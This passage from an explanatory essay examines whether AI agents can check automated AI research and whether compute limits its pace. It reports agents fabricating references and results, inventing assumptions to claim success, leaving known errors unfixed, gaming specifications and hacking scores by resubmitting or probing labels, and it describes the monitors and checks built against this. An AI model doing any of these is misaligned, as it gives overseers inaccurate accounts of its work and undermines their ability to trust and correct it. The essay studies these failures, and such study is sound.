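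Knowledge of earlier work matters even to a company that doesn't care whether a method is new, because the company needs to know whether its current recipe already contains the method or something better. The agents were weak on this point. Their papers cited 16 and 36 sources, compared with 52 and 69 in the human papers on the same questions, and Nguyen judged that the TabPFN paper's contribution largely repeated published work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents chose their own questions within broad themes, including post-training. The agents' papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Language models did at least some of the rating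 and saw only the text, which is how errors in the agents' code escaped notice.

A shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for each paper, so Kirgis and colleagues managed only two. OpenAI still assigns this kind of judgment to people. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company says people "judge which ideas and results to pursue" and decide whether to scale them up.

### The case against trusting intuition

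Some researchers think people overrate their own judgment, at least where a good metric exists. Karpathy concluded this from autoresearch, and the speedrun contributor's record of one working idea in about 30 also supports it. If experts can't predict which of their ideas will work, a laboratory may do better to let agents test them all, provided that a protected final check removes those that scored well by chance.

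Agents have also set records on tasks of this kind. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, where testers scored each solution over 200 runs. Claude Fable took the lead with several new changes, while the earlier models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule.

Expert opinion is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve coauthors to predict the results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Most also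 expected cherry-picked results, but the logs showed no significant sign of them. The coauthors correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts.

These failures are a good reason not to let an expert's hunch overrule a well-run test, but a weaker reason to do without the expert, because someone still has to decide whether the metric measures what the laboratory wants. According to its title, the image-contest write-up found that Fable gamed the specification as well as setting the record. In the speedrun, the maintainer could not tell from any score which of the agents' changes were too brittle to merge.

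The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of AI development has a trustworthy score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect quick progress on verifiable goals such as efficiency, but doubt that this will spread to AI research as a whole. OpenAI's researchers gave answers that roughly fit this division when the company asked where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. iXBT reports that the post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of them. The pretraining specialists, whose work has the clearest score, said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

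## Whether AI systems can do the checking themselves

If AI systems could check the work, experts would spend far fewer hours reading agents' logs and papers. Developers have tried having agents rebuild an experiment, having AI reviewers judge the report, writing software that rejects invalid evidence, and scoring the final method on a hidden test.

### Rebuilding the experiment

An agent can check a claimed improvement by building the method from its description and measuring whether the method produces the same gain. This can expose a gain that came from a bug in the original code or from a step the description left out.

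The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues built at Meta, tests this skill on the NanoGPT speedrun. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the next one. It gets no hint, or one or more of three descriptions of what the human contributors changed: pseudocode, a plain-text description, or a summary written like a short paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

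(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the old record took 200 seconds and the next took 180, an agent whose code takes 195 seconds has recovered 25% of the speedup. Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025, each with 20 attempts per task. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled even with detailed ones. Keeping the fastest of 20 independent attempts generally worked at least as well as refining earlier attempts, which suggests that the agents learned little from their failures.

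Newer models are much better. In 2026, METR's best agents found small real gains over a far harder record without any hints. However, a failed reproduction is hard to interpret even when the agent is good. The human record in the benchmark is real, so any shortfall is due to the agent, but a failure to reproduce a new claim could mean either that the claim is false or that the agent made a mistake. If the agent often makes mistakes, its failure is little reason to reject the claim.

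An agent can also report a success it didn't achieve. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a researcher who asks each new model to rebuild a short paper he wrote on evolving 3D shapes. Later models could work from a one-line request and a link, but they sometimes made up an assumption to get around a failure. A checker that does this may confirm a different method from the one it was asked to check.

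Other benchmarks cover a wider range of research. CORE-Bench asks agents to install a paper's code, run it and interpret the output, while PaperBench asks them to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades them against detailed checklists. Outside benchmarks, agents have tried to reproduce calculations from more than a hundred published papers, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Most published calculations are never rerun, because it would take a person days or weeks.

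*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATest, which turns a paper's claims into executable tests. Its evaluation shows how hard it is to measure a checker's accuracy. ARATest raised no false alarms on 19 valid examples, but a checker that wrongly rejected 15% of valid claims would also raise none about 1 time in 20. Of the 504 cases in its records, 485 were violations, so a program that rejected everything would have been right 96% of the time. The automated validators that supplied the correct answers also read evidence using some of the same code as the checker, so a mistake in that code could go unnoticed. According to the paper, a passing verdict doesn't certify a claim, because the tests may leave out something important and no rule ensures that a reviewer will notice.

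### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a finished paper and judges it, as a conference referee would. The best-known example is part of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that writes complete machine-learning papers. A language model writes five reviews, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Its developers compared these decisions with those of ICLR, a leading AI conference. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the AI reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. Random guessing would score 50%. The AI reviewer scored 69% on papers that its model could have seen in training and 66% on papers from 2025, which were probably too recent for the model to have seen. The drop may mean that the model had seen some of the older papers.

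Sakana AI says the AI reviewer matches human performance. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports 66% agreement between human reviewers in a comparable study, the same as the AI reviewer's score on the newer papers. But matching human reviewers is a low standard for confirming a result, since conference committees often disagree with each other. Committees also judge whether a paper is interesting and well argued, and they rarely rerun its experiments.

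Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested whether an AI reviewer can be trusted on its own. In their system, ResearchArena, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper out of 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR 2025.

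Zhang and colleagues then ran the same tool on 200 human-written papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. On average, human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the AI tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. If its reviews are treated as accept-or-reject decisions, the tool accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 62%. If only 1 paper in 10 deserved acceptance, 86% of the papers accepted by a reviewer with these rates would be undeserving.

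Next, the three agents reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code and logs, which they could read but not change. The average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, and almost every paper ended up below the acceptance threshold. Finally, two of the human researchers inspected each paper together with its files. They found these problems:

| Agent | Results or settings don't match the files | Fake or wrong references | Too few experiments | Experiments differ from the plan |
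|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

Codex's papers were the most honest, partly because they claimed less, and many called themselves pilot studies. A paper counted as having too few experiments if, for example, it used a single small data set or one random seed where the question needed more. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. Giving Codex eight H100 processors instead of one older processor did not improve its papers, so its experiments were weak because of how it designed them.

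AI reviewers were stricter when they could see the files, but Zhang and colleagues think the reviewers still overrated the agents' papers. The reviewers also gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. The agents in the study are several releases old, and newer ones may fabricate less often, but they haven't stopped, given that most of the papers in Lee and colleagues' later study failed an integrity check.

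*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines the work of eight AI models on 100 research tasks. It counts 319 cases of superficial self-review and 660 cases where an agent recognized an error but did not correct it, with at least 60 of the latter for each model. A laboratory could therefore gain more by requiring agents to resolve known problems before continuing than by adding another reviewer.

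### Rules that an agent can't skip

Software can enforce that kind of stop. *Verify, Don't Trust* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoPilot, a system that Meta used for 37 days to improve video recommendations. The recommender selects videos to show after a user opens one, choosing from hundreds of millions of candidates. Agents proposed and ran the experiments, each of which took hours and passed through separate systems for data, training, publishing and evaluation.

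EvoPilot treats a comparison between two runs, rather than a single run, as the unit of evidence. Each round works as follows:

1. An agent proposes experiments. A person approves a plan that fixes the starting code, the data, the scoring program, the metric, and the one difference allowed between the old and new versions.
2. Agents carry out the runs, and the system records events and results in a log that agents can add to but not rewrite.
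3. A program checks the files that the runs produced. Both runs must have finished, the actual difference between them must be the approved one, and everything else must match. If any evidence is missing, the program rejects the comparison.
4. A person reviews the comparison. It counts as evidence only if it passes both checks.
5. An agent uses the accepted results to propose the next round, which needs fresh approval.

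The third step catches errors that a check of individual runs would miss. In one incident, two runs finished normally with complete records, and each result was valid, but the results could not be meaningfully compared because the runs had used different versions of the scoring program.

The main case concerns a component that rescored candidate videos. An earlier, simpler agent system had tested it and found that the hit rate (how often the output list included videos that users had watched) fell by 22 percentage points. Both versions were supposed to return 600 videos, but a fault in the evaluation made the old version return 3,000, and a list five times as long will contain more of the right videos. With lists of equal length, the new component raised the hit rate by 3.20 points. In a seven-day randomized test on real users, it raised the company's measure of good search results by 0.66%.

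The false result here was a missed improvement. Experts had dropped the idea after testing it by hand, and the first agent system would have rejected it permanently. The test on users also confirmed the gain in the setting where Meta would use it, so nobody had to extrapolate from a smaller system. A team that trains large language models from scratch has no final test that takes so few resources.

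However, the required human review exposed the mismatch in list length, and Fu and colleagues added an automatic check for it only after the study. They then replayed old and deliberately altered records to test ten safeguards, which rejected the invalid comparisons and accepted the valid ones. This test shows that the rules catch errors their designers already know about. EvoPilot also leaves the choice of research direction, the meaning of the metrics, and any exceptions to people.

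Few other systems have checks this strong. Ding and colleagues found nine systems in their review that complete the whole research loop without a person. Seven of them only rerun experiments mechanically. The developers of the eighth say it has a real check, but no outsider has confirmed this. The ninth has outside confirmation but predates language-model agents.

### Anthropic's hidden tests

Two Anthropic experiments tested whether the methods AI agents found still worked on data and models that the agents hadn't used in their search. Both concern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

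In the first, from April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods, while the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

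Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the methods carried over to other settings. The best method, found on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was twice the human score on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The small experiments had used a strong model with 4 billion parameters.

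That failure came from testing a single idea, and the team suspects that a richer way of reading the large model's preferences might have worked. Still, the team concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

Testing on hidden data didn't always expose the hacks. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Methods that exploited such patterns also scored well on the hidden test, because it contained the same patterns. Another hack was to find the correct label by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had predicted none of these hacks.

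The second experiment, from August 2026, had stricter checks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery of the user, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training a small open model on one processor.

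The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five public benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize.

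A method also had to pass several other checks:

- Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method, which nobody could change after seeing the result.
- A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model. The evaluator refused to score code that hadn't passed.
- The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
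- The operating system kept one benchmark per fault out of the agents' reach.

For each of the ten faults, the top method did better than the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent test of the winners. They tested the winners with Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The winners did better than the untreated models in almost every case, and their gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

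This is good evidence that the methods work beyond the benchmarks the agents used to find them. But an untreated model is a weak baseline, so the team also asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their idea after seeing results. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults.

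That comparison favours the agents. They had optimized their methods on the same benchmarks the team used to compare the two groups, and their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to let agents find promising methods that people then refine, not as a direct comparison.

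The team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these reached the top three of its leaderboard, but no method that involved cheating became a reported result. The same model did the research and checked it for cheating. The check relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may become less revealing in later models.

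A model 4.7 times as large as a small one is still much smaller than a production model. In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Opus 4.8, so its methods didn't have to transfer from a smaller model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 used Petri to guide its search, so some of the 65% is probably luck, and the team measured only the ten faults. The test still shows that agents can test a change on a production-size model when the change needs little training.

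### Is checking easier than inventing?

One argument for automating confirmation is that people usually find it easier to recognize a good answer than to produce one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. If that holds for AI systems too, models that can invent improvements should be able to check them. They could read every log instead of a sample, and do the reruns that people skip. Kirgis and colleagues add that a reliable judge of research could speed up progress, because developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training. They couldn't tell whether current AI reviewers are good enough. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, as the human experts did, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

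More checkers add little if they all miss the same errors. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 30% of errors. If five reviewers miss errors independently, only about 0.2% of errors will get past all of them. But suppose 20% of errors are undetectable to every reviewer of this kind, and each reviewer misses an eighth of the rest. One reviewer still misses 30%, but five or even five hundred together miss about 20%. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, probably share many blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* makes the same point about independence.

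*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such errors could lead to false confidence even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Automated alignment research could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with a critical mistake that neither people nor agents notice. The danger is smaller for a claimed gain in training efficiency, because training the next large model will show whether the changes worked together, though not which ones helped, but a flaw in a safety argument may not show up in any measurement before it causes harm.

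A checker also adds little if the test itself is wrong. Any number of agents could have rerun the weak-to-strong method on the 4-billion-parameter model and correctly confirmed its score without learning that it wouldn't help Sonnet 4. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* notes that protected validation can stop a false claim but can't repair a poor proxy, so the search may still waste its whole budget. Finding out whether the small test predicts the large one requires running some large tests.

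So checking an improvement is easier than inventing one when the check can run on the system that will use the improvement, as with Meta's recommendations or a faster kernel. The advantage is much smaller for a new architecture, because proposing it and testing it in a small model takes little compute, but testing it at full size takes a great deal.

### Which costs automation removes

Automation mainly saves expert hours. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent's model use cost about $4 an hour. Suppose checking a result takes 16 hours of work in addition to the training runs, and a GPU-hour costs $2. The first two rows of this table use the 150-run comparison described in the section on baselines.

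| Training needed for the check | GPU-hours | Total cost with an expert | Total cost with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 speedrun models (124 million parameters) | 29 | $2,460 | $120 | 95% |
| 150 models with 1.2 billion parameters | 19,000 | $40,400 | $38,100 | 6% |
| One model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | $5.6 million | under 0.1% |

The costs in the table apply only if the agent does the work as well as the expert. If a person still has to spend two hours approving the plan and reading the result, the cost in the first row rises from $120 to $420, but the other two hardly change.

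Agents could also reduce the compute by stopping hopeless runs early or reusing earlier work. EvoPilot saved about five GPU-hours by reusing one published model in several comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether an experiment will succeed before running it. To predict the results of large runs, such a model would need to train on large runs, and every laboratory has few of those.

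Long tasks cause the same problem even when the model is small. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many such runs to observe them reliably, so the team expects slower progress on those faults.

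## How far confirmation limits the pace of automated research

Even if agents do all the checking, any check that trains a model takes processor time. A laboratory's supply of processors therefore limits how many improvements it can confirm in a year, however many its agents propose.

### A simple limit

Let C be the compute that a laboratory has for experiments in a year, c the compute needed to test one idea properly, and b the base rate, the share of tested ideas that are real improvements. The laboratory can test at most C/c ideas, so

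confirmed gains per year ≤ C × b / c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory's experiments can use as much compute each year as ten full-scale runs, that a proper test uses 1% of the compute of a full-scale run, and that 1 idea in 20 is a real improvement. If its tests never miss a real improvement, the laboratory can test 1,000 ideas a year and confirm 50 improvements. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

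| | Ideas proposed | Ideas tested | Gains confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Half as many ideas | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| A hundred times as many ideas, equally good | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Twice the share of real improvements | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Half the compute per test | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Adding agents helps until they produce 1,000 ideas a year, after which it only lengthens the queue for testing. Choosing ideas better could multiply the number of confirmed gains by at most 20, to 1,000, because every test would then confirm one. To confirm more than that, the laboratory needs more compute or tests that use less of it.

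Extra ideas become useful again if the laboratory can screen them. Suppose a quick screen takes a hundredth of the compute of a proper test, and passes 80% of real improvements and 5% of useless ideas. About 9% of ideas then go on to the proper test, and the average idea takes a tenth as much compute as before. The laboratory can handle about 10,000 ideas a year and confirm about 410 gains. If the screen took no compute at all, the laboratory would confirm fewer than 50 more, because more than half of the proper tests would still go to useless ideas. A more accurate screen would help more, but one run at small scale would still miss some gains that depend on scale.

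Progress also takes more compute as the remaining gains get smaller. If the typical gain halves, confirming each one takes four times as much compute for half the improvement, so the improvement per GPU-hour falls to an eighth. This applies only to gains small enough for random variation to hide.

The formula leaves out calendar time. If a round of tests takes a month and each round builds on the last, the laboratory can run only twelve rounds a year, however many processors it has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists the fixed compute available for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of models as separate obstacles that could prevent runaway progress.

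### When labor can replace compute

In the simple formula, extra labor is worthless once the queue is full. In practice, people or agents with more time could design smaller tests, catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic improvement, K is the compute for experiments, L is the research labor of people and AI systems together, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily labor can replace compute. At ρ = 1, they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, the function becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), and more labor always helps, though by less each time. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If it is very negative, Y depends almost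 entirely on whichever input is scarcer, as in the simple formula.

A negative ρ puts a ceiling on progress. Set K to 1 and α to 0.5, so that the two inputs have equal weight. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y_max = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.2, this is 2⁵, or 32, so unlimited labor would make progress 32 times faster. The next table gives the speed-up for different amounts of labor, with compute held at its present level.

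| Labor, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.0x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 4.9x | 10x | 18x | 32x |
| 1,000,000x | 5.6x | 24x | 109x | 1,000x |
| Unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | 1,024x | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note published by Forethought, Tom Davidson sets out the case for a ceiling and then argues against it. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. As an objection, researchers at Epoch AI had cited a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital (σ) at 0.7. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of capital, and it equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ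 of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6x.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which is higher than nearly all the economic estimates he cites (−1.2 to −0.15). He discounts those estimates for several reasons. In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital often varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise labor by several orders of magnitude. They reflect increases in the number of workers, but not in workers' ability or speed. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times faster if all its staff matched its best employee than if they all matched its median employee. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking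 AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks.

Davidson also finds the implied ceilings too low. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and doubts one below 30x. Abundant labor could find better ideas, shrink experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimize every part of the software. In the simple formula, these measures raise b or lower c. But Davidson reached his figures by thinking through such measures and discussing them with AI researchers, and nobody has measured how much they would raise the ceiling. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low.

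Finally, he argues that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that compute doesn't block, such as better software around a finished model or better training data. Some improvements do take little compute to confirm, particularly in inference and parts of post-training. It is less clear that a laboratory could get very far with these alone.

Davidson says that with ρ between −0.2 and 0, the limit would make little difference until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, the limit seems to matter sooner: with 1,000 times today's labor, progress is 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if it is 0. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

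History seems to support him. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* notes that compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Research labor has grown much less. If ρ were well below zero, labor should by now limit research so tightly that more compute hardly helps, yet laboratories keep buying it.

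One objection raised in reply to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests at a substantial fraction of the size of the largest models. That number did not grow with compute, because the largest models grew too. According to the reply, extra compute might well have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run experiments larger than AlexNet.

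Davidson finds this version of the objection harder to answer with historical evidence. He guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run has stayed level or fallen slightly over the past decade. If so, labor has fallen far behind raw compute but not far behind this input, and past progress is compatible with a clearly negative ρ.

### Two estimates from laboratories' spending

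In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for both versions of the argument. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. Over that time, the share of companies' research budgets going to compute rose. If companies could not replace labor with compute, the share going to staff would have risen instead. With plain compute as the input, σ is 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. Any σ above 1 means there is no ceiling.

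In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × K_research / K_training

K_training is the compute for the company's released models, and x is larger if the company can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. The price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still put a growing share of their budgets into compute, which suggests that they can't easily do without these experiments. The estimate of σ here is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

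| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which makes labor and compute complements instead of substitutes. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 300x. Within one standard error (0.10) of that estimate, the ceiling ranges from 14x to practically no limit.

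A more basic problem with the near-frontier estimate is that the researchers had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also makes research compute per employee, the quantity they try to explain, equal to a third of training compute divided by headcount. Since training compute is also one of the explanatory variables, the only new information in that quantity is the change in headcount. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

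The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Even with perfect data, the study would measure how companies divide their budgets between people and compute. Companies use research compute for exploring and tuning as well as confirming, so σ can't show how much of the limit comes from confirmation.

### Cheaper tests and a rising frontier

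Davidson's most direct answer to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that ability on the same processors. The number of experiments, assumed fixed in the objection, would then grow along with labor.

Whitfill and Wu's model of progress shows how much this would matter:

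growth of A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F combines compute and labor as in the CES function. As algorithms improve, improvements of a given percentage get easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once.

If experiment compute K is fixed and σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate without end only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any automation. But if better algorithms multiply effective experiment compute by as much as they multiply AI labor, both inputs to F grow in proportion to A, and so does F. The condition then becomes φ + λ > 1 for any σ. According to earlier research they cite, this is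 possible, though the evidence is mixed.

METR's interviews and estimates from the NanoGPT speedrun weakly suggest that φ is close to 1, because the human effort behind each 1% gain hardly changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range, and its effort figures are rough.

The reply to Davidson is that laboratories don't keep testing at a fixed ability. When algorithms improve, they usually train a better model with at least as much compute, and then want to know what works for the one after that. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for E, more efficient algorithms stretch research compute and training compute equally, so the ratio stays the same. The simple limit can be rewritten in the same way. If a proper test takes a share f of a full-scale run, then

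confirmed gains per year ≤ (C / K_training) × b / f

This formula does not include algorithmic efficiency. In the earlier example, C equaled ten full-scale runs and f was 1%. If the laboratory doubles its experiment compute but its next model takes three times as much compute to train, it can test 667 ideas instead of 1,000 and confirm 33 gains instead of 50.

A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its largest model at the same level of ability for a while, so that each improvement reduces the compute its tests need. It would then have to extrapolate to anything larger, and it might miss the point at which a method stops scaling, the risk that Sholto Douglas described. It could also try to reduce f. Halving f doubles the number of confirmed gains, as doubling experiment compute would, provided the smaller tests are as reliable.

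Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer worldwide. This is evidence against the reply, but it deserves limited weight for two reasons. First, the worldwide count matters less than how many near-frontier experiments each leading company can run, and a company could run as many as before if its research budget grew as fast as its models. Second, progress can look steady without new discoveries because some earlier ones, such as the Transformer, give larger gains at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that earlier analyses of a software explosion ignored the compute limit that such gains create. It adds that some of those analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting the estimates makes an explosion look more likely.

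### What researchers say about the limit

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that a company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor. Compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have their own processors. The researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress, and how much time a laboratory would save by running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible.

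| Researcher | Overall pace | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x over 3 years of normal progress, 3x over 30 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3x over 5 years | More than from removing all bugs (1.5x to 2x) |
| 3 | 20x over 60 years | 10x |
| 4 | 10x over 3 years, about 3x over 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3x over 3 years, 5x to 10x over 10 | 15% to 20% |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as 2x to 20x. In the CES function with equal weights, 900 times the labor gives a 2x speed-up if ρ is about −1 and a 20x speed-up if ρ is about −0.07. The five researchers' estimates therefore vary about as widely as the economic estimates.

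The overall figures cover everything a laboratory does to improve its models, including writing code and choosing directions. The last column relates more closely to confirmation because it concerns how far small tests can replace large ones. Its figures range from 5% to tenfold. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. The researchers came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers their views most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress.

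Douglas gave another estimate from inside a laboratory, guessing that the Gemini program would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", according to a reader's comment at Inference Magazine. If ρ is 0, the pace of progress is proportional to compute to the power 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. If doubling both inputs also doubles the pace, the power for labor is 0.3. Ten times the labor would then make progress twice as fast, and 900 times the labor would make it about 8 times as fast, which is in the middle of the interview range.

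But his guess was about compute for the whole program, and more processors would have let the team try more ideas and train larger models as well as confirm more gains. The same comment asks what he would have said about ten times as much intellectual labor at his own level. His answer would have tested the 0.3 figure directly.

### When compute is not the limit

The speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had the opposite experience. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Two prolific contributors had set about 25 records between them and had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, or around $300 per record. They said each record took about 24 hours of work on average, worth $3,600 at METR's rate of $150 an hour, so compute was less than a tenth of the total cost.

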